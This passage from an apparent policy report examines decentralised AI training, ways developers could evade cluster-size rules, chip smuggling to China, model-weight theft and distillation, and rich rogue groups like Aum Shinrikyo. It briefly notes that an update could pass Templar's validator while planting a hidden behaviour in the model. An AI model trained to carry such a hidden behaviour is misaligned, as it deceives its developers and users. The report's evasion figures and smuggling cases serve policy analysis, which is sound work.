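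If each participant brought the minimum number of chips, at most about 160 worked on Covenant-72B at once. They would fit in twenty servers, which a small company could rent in one building. The run is good evidence that strangers can train a model together over the internet, but weaker evidence that they can assemble more computing power than a small company could rent.

Pluralis-8B is the best example of training on home computers. A gaming card has too little memory to train a whole copy of a large model, so Pluralis divided the model into seven stages and gave each computer one stage. A piece of text passes through one computer per stage, and corrections then travel back. Pluralis made this possible by compressing the signals between stages about a hundredfold.

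Avraham and colleagues recorded machines joining the network 669 times and leaving it 607 times over 40 days, but training continued and the finished model was almost as good as a conventionally trained one. The network processed 63% as much text as a conventional H100 cluster with the same total computing power would have. In smaller experiments, training still worked when some machines were ten times slower than others, and quality suffered only when more than about 15% of the machines failed to take part in the averaging.

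Other work on distributed training does not involve volunteers' machines. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using chips in data centres with links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a large company could link about a dozen sites to draw 10 gigawatts of power for one training run. That would help the leading companies find enough electricity, but each site would still be enormous.

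Prime Intellect also moved away from scattered hardware with its later models. For INTELLECT-2, hundreds of computers helped to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, through reinforcement learning. This work suits a loose network better than training from scratch does, because most of the computers only have to run the model on problems and return its answers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the researchers could not tell whether the scattered training was to blame. Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

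### How far volunteers could get

Grok 4's training run used about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B's and almost 20,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B's. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, the largest decentralised runs would catch up with frontier runs after about five and a half years.

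Epoch AI doubts that they will. It is less concerned about bandwidth than about the number of chips such networks can attract, which it estimates from two older projects. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the project could do 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The second is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

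From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger. For a run like Covenant-72B, that means between 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The top of the range is above today's largest known run, but frontier runs will also have grown by the time a decentralised run reaches that size. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up this decade.

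Both precedents probably make the prospects look better than they are. Folding@home could give each volunteer a separate calculation, while computers that train a model have to keep exchanging large updates. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's raw speed does not translate directly to AI. Bitcoin mining chips can do only one kind of calculation, so building an AI network would require persuading people to spend the $30 billion again. The 2026 runs do not continue the earlier trend either. Covenant-72B was no larger than the biggest run Epoch AI had counted in December 2025, and Pluralis-8B was much smaller.

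Better algorithms will not easily close the gap, because the large companies can use them too. Kryś and colleagues expect the leaders to quickly adopt any useful advance in decentralised training, and Google, which already has the data centres, developed DiLoCo. A volunteer network could still produce a good open-weight model some distance behind the frontier, but it is unlikely to be a close enough rival to make a leading company take less care.

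### Finding, paying and checking strangers

A network that needs thousands of chips has to give their owners a reason to lend them. Templar pays participants through Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency. Pluralis hopes to reward contributors with a share in the model. Because each computer holds only one stage of the model, no contributor can take the whole model, and the group could in principle sell access to it and divide the income. Neither scheme has yet raised money on the scale of a frontier run. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the leading start-ups in the field had raised a total of about $145 million, less than a third of what Grok 4's final training run cost.

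Paying strangers to contribute attracts cheats, who might copy another participant's update to collect the reward without doing the work, or send in a harmful one. Templar uses a program called a validator to test a sample of the updates. The validator measures how well the model predicts some text before and after applying an update. It also compares the improvement on text the participant was supposed to use with the improvement on other text, which helps to expose copying. The software then scales each update against the typical size so that no single participant can dominate the average. In each round, 24 participants submitted updates and the validator accepted 17, on average.

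These checks reward updates that improve the model's predictions. An update that improved predictions but also planted a hidden behaviour might pass. A company worried about disloyal engineers can at least examine its staff and training data, whereas participants in an open network may be anonymous.

Recruitment also makes such a project public. Pluralis showed its run on an online dashboard, and Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 Templar participants from the public blockchain. A terrorist group that asked strangers for computing power would also reveal its plans to the police. If it relied only on trusted members, it would be limited to the chips they could buy.

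Detecting a project is easier than stopping it. Kryś and colleagues fear that authorities could not shut down a network with no central organiser, because the remaining computers could keep training after some were seized. They add that no existing training network has reached that point. Templar depends on a validator to choose the updates and on Cloudflare to store them. At Pluralis, a single program admits every computer to the run. A court order could probably halt training on either network, although this would become harder if the developers removed these central parts.

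### Rules based on the size of a cluster

A wealthy developer that wanted to escape regulation could buy its own chips and spread them over many small sites, without recruiting anyone. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. It threatens any law that enforces a limit on training compute by finding big clusters. Kryś and colleagues did not know how likely anyone was to try it, but thought that checks on cloud customers were developing too slowly to prevent it.

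Rahman, who works with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated the cost of training this way under the strictest rule anyone has proposed, a draft treaty that would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. In his simulation, a developer that kept every site below this size could reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a training run with $1.6 million of hardware. Passing the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would take $31 million, and California's 10<sup>26</sup> would take $3.8 billion.

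The first two sums are within reach of many companies and some criminal groups. The third pays for a surprisingly poor model. The developer would need about 4,700 sites and would waste so much computation that the model would only match one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in one data centre, about the size of the run for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Rahman considers this measure too harsh on models trained somewhat longer than ideal, but this model would be trained about fifty times longer than is ideal for its size.

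All these numbers are uncertain. Rahman based his simulation on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, and extended the results to networks up to 250 times larger. He is confident that scattered clusters could pass the legal thresholds, but much less confident about costs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Rahman's main suggestion for closing the gap is to limit memory as well as processing power. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can hold a large model and still fall under a limit on processing power. He would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The largest model that fits at one unregistered site would shrink from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. The developer would then have to train a smaller model for much longer than is efficient, or divide a larger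 one between sites, as Pluralis did. Rahman estimates that the developer would need five times as many sites to reach the same quality, and that a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run would cost about 50% more.

A 50% increase would not stop a determined developer, and Rahman rates the limit as only moderately effective. The limit helps more by increasing the number of sites, because each one needs equipment, rent and staff, and any employee might report the project. He would therefore combine the limit with rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and audits of suspicious purchases. He expects whistleblowers to be much more useful against private groups than against a foreign government, which can silence its employees.

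The evidence from actual runs is mixed. Everyone who contributed to Covenant-72B would have had to register under the draft treaty even without the new limit, because eight B200s exceed 16 H100s in both processing power and memory. Pluralis-8B is a harder case for Rahman's proposal. Its participants used gaming computers far too small for any sensible register to cover, and dividing the model among them reduced efficiency less than one might have feared. If that result holds for much larger models, a memory limit will slow developers down less than Rahman calculated.

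The limit would also affect more ordinary users over time. Rahman notes that a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so most laboratories and small businesses would fall below the limit. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s has 2,304 gigabytes. Regulators would have to keep raising the limit to exempt these users, and each increase would let developers train larger models at unregistered sites.

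Barnett suggests that if a memory limit proved too weak, governments could register even smaller clusters, which would require more intrusive monitoring, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. He would also restrict research that improves decentralised training. This would hinder companies, which use the same methods to keep ordinary training going when chips fail. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised networks, which could learn from private data, such as conversations or the data that cars record, without collecting it in one place, and could produce models that no single company controls.

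By every estimate, scattering the chips increases the number needed, which is why Rahman thinks a register of individual chips would be one of the strongest defences, especially against private groups. A developer that spread its hardware over thousands of sites would still have to buy it from somebody. The register would be much less useful if large numbers of chips had already disappeared from official records.

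## Chip smuggling and the copying of models

Smuggled AI chips can disappear from official records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and brokers, shell companies and a few people inside the server industry have profited from evading the restrictions. Thieves can also steal a finished model's weights, and a rival can collect the model's answers and train on them.

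### How many chips reach China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Their report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

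Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order in bulk from server makers and re-export part of the delivery. Because the number of such companies and the size of their orders are uncertain, they ran a simulation that repeatedly drew both at random from plausible ranges and recorded the totals. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though they may have exaggerated.

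A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 higher, at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and roughly as much as xAI owned at the time. A developer with all of these chips in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in about sixteen days, but the chips went to many buyers.

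Epoch AI used two methods to reach its figure. It began the first with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second method, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For example, 75 sellers handling 1,600 chips each a year would move 120,000 in total. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

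The agreement is encouraging, but two cases account for almost 90% of the chips on the first list, and no court has ruled on the full allegations in either. One concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI treated the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled.

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some of the gap could come from differences in how the two countries classify goods, but it is large enough to make the lowest estimates of smuggling hard to believe.

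### The smugglers in court

The other large case involves people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that servers worth $510 million arrived within two months in 2025.

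Prosecutors say the group deceived inspectors with dummy servers. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, but the real ones had allegedly gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The night before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a camera recorded men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another.

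One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October and awaits sentencing in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

Smaller operators can still smuggle significant amounts of hardware. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The scheme received more than $50 million in funding from China. In a related case, workers at American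 warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand, Sandkyan.

Hsu's plea agreement indicates that 1,776 of his chips reached China. That many H100s would take almost sixteen years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but just over two months to repeat the final run of DeepSeek's V3. A middleman with a small company can therefore supply enough chips for a serious developer, even if not for a frontier one.

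Hsu also needed little money of his own. The Wire China found in court documents that a firm called Fortune Global wired him $1.5 million in January 2025. Two days later he paid the same sum to Lenovo as the deposit on a $55.6 million order.

Smugglers can be identified and have money and homes to lose, so prison should deter them better than it deters terrorists. But a case can take years to build, and the sentences can be short. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips unlawfully (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The potential profits are also large. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, more than double what the Commerce Department's export bureau spent on enforcement in a year.

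Sellers' checks sometimes stop suspect sales. In 2023, three men allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million by posing as agents for a buyer in Thailand. The seller's compliance controls blocked the sale, and a later order for 500 more also failed, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

### Who received the chips

The known buyers are overwhelmingly Chinese companies and institutions. One broker handled a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for an electrical appliance maker. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the defence industry.

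Prosecutors have also alleged direct links to the Chinese state and its arms makers. An FBI official said that Greg Lui, a Californian arrested in October 2026 over more than $300 million of servers, had sold to the Chinese government, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei Shao to the Super Micro case and alleged that the conspirators had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Shao owns a company that makes parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026). Epoch AI had counted the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips as separate batches, so its list of known cases is too long if the two overlap.

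There is no public evidence that smuggled AI chips have reached a terrorist group or a criminal gang for AI work. The Hsu case mentions unnamed "other destinations" besides China and Hong Kong, but nothing suggests a gang was the customer. A small group has little reason to pay smugglers, who can charge double the normal price, when it can rent two servers or buy them legally. Black-market chips are most useful to a buyer that wants thousands and cannot get them openly.

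Even Chinese companies can often use restricted chips without smuggling them, because export law generally allows them to rent the chips in data centres outside China, as long as neither the customer nor the purpose is prohibited.

### Checking where a chip is

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a way to check a chip's location that is harder to fake than paperwork or stickers. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. The signature proves which chip replied, and because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

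Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending it a signal, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds each way. The chip is therefore within 400 kilometres if the whole route is fibre, and within 600 kilometres whatever the route. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China.

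A chip can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow reply doesn't establish where a chip is, because one in Malaysia with a poor connection may look as distant as one in Shenzhen. Cables also take detours and routers add delays, so the method can usually confirm a country or region but not a building. The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply in under a millisecond to confirm that a chip was on the Vietnamese side.

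A smuggler could beat the check by extracting the key from the chip and leaving a small device with the key near the landmark. That requires expert work on every chip, which is much harder than moving a sticker. A simpler method is to keep the chip offline. The authorities would know the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was. That would still be an improvement, because an inspector could ask the owner about it within weeks instead of discovering a warehouse of dummies a year later.

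Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind, but smugglers would not choose to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. It would not require any change to the hardware, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in spring 2026, but it was still before Congress in May. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

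The obstacles are mainly commercial and political. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence" of chip diversion, which is hard to defend after the guilty pleas. But he has reason to worry that foreign buyers may prefer hardware that does not send data to an American company. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its legally sold H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely.

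In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced another export rule, under which advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. This makes the usual smuggling routes harder to use, though smugglers can move to other countries.

### The Khan network

Private dealers have sold the means to build dangerous technology before. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that did research for the uranium company URENCO. He took home designs for URENCO's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From about 1987 he also sold the technology abroad through a network of engineers, businessmen and front companies.

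Iran bought drawings and parts, North Korea received sample centrifuges, and Libya ordered almost a complete weapons programme. The IAEA's 2004 reports on Libya listed 20 assembled centrifuges, parts for 200 more, an order for 10,000 of a better type, nearly two tonnes of uranium in the form that centrifuges use, and documents on how to design and make a bomb. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and a company in Dubai handled shipments.

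A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network lasted about sixteen years. American and British intelligence agencies watched it for several of those years and recruited members of a Swiss family that supplied it. In October 2003 officials diverted the ship *BBC China* to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December and handed over records that exposed the network. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day and never let American investigators question him.

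Chip smugglers use some of the same tricks, including shell companies, false end users and shipments through Malaysia. Khan's network collapsed once the authorities exposed the few people whose rare expertise it depended on. Chip smuggling is harder to stop in this respect because it needs no such expertise, and buyers who lose one seller can turn to another. Reporters have found dozens of sellers in China, where reselling restricted chips is legal.

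The goods differ even more. Centrifuges have few uses, so a shipment of their parts is suspicious anywhere, while companies all over the world buy AI chips for ordinary work. Khan's customers also needed years to enrich uranium with his goods, and Libya never succeeded, whereas a chip is usable as soon as it is installed. But chips soon become outdated, and owning them does not give someone the knowledge to build a model. Khan's theft of the centrifuge designs more closely resembles the theft of a model's weights, because a copy of either can save its new owner years of research.

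Khan's known customers were all states. The recorded cases of chip smuggling are similar, since the sellers are private but the demand comes from a country with factories, engineers and money.

### Stealing the weights

How hard it is to steal a model depends on who is trying. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, sorts attackers into five levels, each with a rough budget for a single operation. RAND is an American research organisation that has long worked on defence.

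| Level | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, well-funded terrorist group or disloyal employee | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
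| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND paired each level with a security standard that would probably stop an attacker at that level. A company at security level 3, for example, should be able to keep out most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

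Companies only partly disclose how secure they are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its security was designed to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that targeted it specifically. That is close to RAND's level 3, except that it does not cover sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year recommended level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for those that could automate it, but this does not show that Google has reached either level. When Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's doubts about level 5 as a reason one company could not promise such security alone.

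One of Anthropic's defences limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours through a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take nine days, which gives the defenders time to notice.

Cheap, capable hacking agents may soon make RAND's estimates of attackers' budgets outdated. Nevo and colleagues measured attackers' resources mainly in people and time, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network for a median cost of $168. An amateur with a similar model could perhaps do what used to take a professional team. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, so the effect on model theft is uncertain.

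No leading company has publicly confirmed that a thief took the weights of one of its best closed models. Several lesser incidents are on record:

- In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week.
- In the same year a hacker read an internal OpenAI discussion forum where employees described their work. The New York Times reported in 2024 that he had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.
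- In January 2024 an unreleased Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies.
- In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission, through a contractor's access. Anthropic said it was investigating.

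In four of the five cases, the way in was a person or organisation with legitimate access. This is the weak point in Davidson et al.'s proposal to share the strongest models with outside parties. The Mythos group could use the model but apparently did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. A thief with the weights could keep running the model indefinitely, as anyone can with an open-weight release.

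### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, without breaking into the developer's systems. The rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and the leading companies' terms forbid it.

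On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had evaded this restriction by using resellers that spread requests over many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

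OpenAI had told a congressional committee earlier that month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models through disguised routes. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

The three companies did not answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's figures at the time. When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it considered unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation by OpenAI more fully, in a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. It denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them deliberately.

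Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attributions, which rest on its own records of accounts and internet addresses, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of training R1, so the 150,000 exchanges attributed to it would be a modest supplement. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax would be a very large collection if the company used most of them for training rather than just testing.

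DeepSeek's own work provides some of the best evidence of what distillation can transfer. DeepSeek trained Qwen-32B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on those 800,000 examples, most of which came from R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, the training cost more and the model scored only 47%.

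Copying can also take very little data. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. The training greatly improved the model's mathematics. It took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which a group could fit in two servers or rent for that time for about $14.

But the Qwen models had already learned most of what they needed from ordinary training, and the examples mainly taught them to use it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers, and human judges at first rated the resulting models about as highly as ChatGPT. Closer tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had hardly improved on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. Starting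 from a better base model helped much more than collecting more answers.

A distiller therefore gets neither the original model's weights nor its broad knowledge, and must start with a strong model of its own. Leading companies also hide most of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Dangerous skills may be harder to collect than ordinary ones, because a model that refuses a question about weapons gives the distiller nothing to train on. But the copy may not refuse such questions itself unless its maker trains it to.

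Chip smuggling and model copying affect the race mainly by bringing followers closer to the leader, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model makes the leader take less care. Distillation alone rarely takes a follower past the model it copies, but it can save time and compute that the follower then spends on its own research.

Companies can make their models harder to copy by checking who their customers are, watching for thousands of accounts that ask similar questions, and sharing warnings with one another. They cannot block copying completely while they sell useful answers to the public.

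## Wealthy rogue groups: Aum Shinrikyo and North Korea's hackers

The known buyers of smuggled chips are mostly Chinese companies. A rogue group with enough money could buy them too, and at least two groups have had that much. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had about $1 billion in assets around the time it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. North Korea's hackers, who work for a government but get their money through crime, stole about six times that amount from one company in October 2026. Nobody has shown that either group tried to train a frontier model, but their records show how much a group that has to work in secret can do with money and determination.

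### Aum's money and scientists

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided that his followers should start it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the change to 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and a larger following in Russia.

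The $1 billion figure is a Japanese government estimate, which the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations repeated in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Members handed over their savings and homes. The cult also ran noodle shops, sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 a bottle and collected $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving town. Its computer retailer paid a Taiwanese supplier about $300 million for computers and parts over three years, according to Japanese press reports.

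Aum recruited on university campuses, and its "ministry" of science and technology had more than 300 members. Physicists, doctors and an engineer from Japan's space agency joined the cult. Its chief chemist reportedly joined because the cult had better laboratories than his university.

### Why one weapons programme failed and another killed

Asahara's inner circle pursued both biological and chemical weapons. The biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1993, members produced tonnes of material and released it in Tokyo and near two American naval bases, but it apparently harmed nobody, not even a member who fell into a tank of it. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium it tried to grow.

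On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas the cult's chemists had made, on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured 6,252, according to figures quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011).

In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) tried to explain the difference by interviewing and writing to former leaders, some of them on death row. They found that the cult had plenty of money, information and materials but lacked practical skill. Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said at the launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (quoted in CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011), whereas he thought a trained chemist could follow a recipe. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses for his doctorate and had little feel for bacteria.

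Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. About a dozen leaders did most of the important work, which kept the programmes hidden but shut out people who might have spotted the mistakes. Asahara could order and fund a project at once, but he could also leave it to somebody with poor judgment, and nobody could object.

Danzig and colleagues are more worried by the cult's persistence than reassured by its incompetence. Its leaders kept going despite accidents and failed attacks. After the cult's biological weapons failed, Asahara suspected that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to mislead groups like his. Danzig and colleagues therefore advise treating a terrorist group's failures as a warning that it may later succeed.

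Police could probably have stopped Aum earlier. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The leaders assumed a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure can badly disrupt such work even when it does not deter the people behind it. But the pressure did not last, and when neighbours complained of a foul smell in 1993, officers took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. Japan also had no law against making poison gas.

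### How far the comparison with AI holds

Researchers have published many of the methods and much of the software for training large models, but training one also takes experience. Engineers have to choose the data, notice when a run is going wrong and work out why, and the leading companies publish little about how they do this. A cult that put a loyal but inexperienced follower in charge could waste a lot of computing time, much as Aum wasted tonnes of growth medium.

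In other respects AI would suit a group like Aum better than biology did. Training a model is legal almost everywhere, so the group would have to hide only its purpose. It could set up an ordinary-looking company and hire engineers who did not know whom they were working for. Aum similarly staffed its weapons plants with followers who, Bleek thinks, often did not know what they were making. Because Aum already sold computers, it could also have ordered thousands of chips without attracting much attention. A failed training run would waste time and money, but it would not poison the staff or prompt complaints from neighbours.

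However, Aum could not have afforded to compete with the leading AI developers. Its $1 billion would be worth roughly $2 billion today, about what Grok 4 may have cost to develop in 2025, including failed experiments, but much of that wealth was in land and buildings. Aum could have afforded to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, but any group can now download a better one.

### The theft from Binance

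North Korea's hackers have much more money. Around 29 October 2026, they stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Within days, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also blames for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The research firm Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion of losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hacks, so the Binance theft apparently accounts for almost half.

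Investigators disagree about how much AI contributed to the attack. Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI. He said the new element was the victim's use of AI, not the attacker's.

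The thieves laundered the money through about 12,000 wallets, starting on a new one every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson of the analytics firm Elliptic thought this was more likely the work of ordinary automated software under human supervision than of an AI agent. Segal and Robinson are both outsiders, and the attackers destroyed many of their traces, but from what is known so far, this looks like a patient, well-organised crime in which AI was useful at one point. North Korean hackers stole $1.4 billion from Bybit without any publicly known help of that kind.

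The thieves will not be able to spend all of the money. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) reported that exchanges and other platforms had frozen about $2.7 billion of it, and that American prosecutors had obtained court orders covering $1.2 billion by 12 November. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) then announced a forfeiture case that would let the government take ownership of more than $1.1 billion. Returning the money is slower, and Binance had recovered $28 million by 2 December, less than 0.5% of its loss, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026).

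Freezing the coins is deterrence by denial, and it worked on over 40% of the haul. Punishment is less useful because North Korea is already under heavy sanctions and its hackers live where no American court can reach them. TraderTraitor also usually passes stolen coins to Chinese launderers straight away for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze, the threat researcher Michael Barnhart told Greig.

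### What the stolen money could buy

Nvidia's B300 chips would probably cost the hackers roughly $60,000 each, including a share of the server and the network, or twice that on the black market. Each B300 is equivalent to about 2.25 H100s. The table shows how many chips the money would buy and how long they would take to repeat Grok 4's final training run, if the owners used them as efficiently as xAI used its own.

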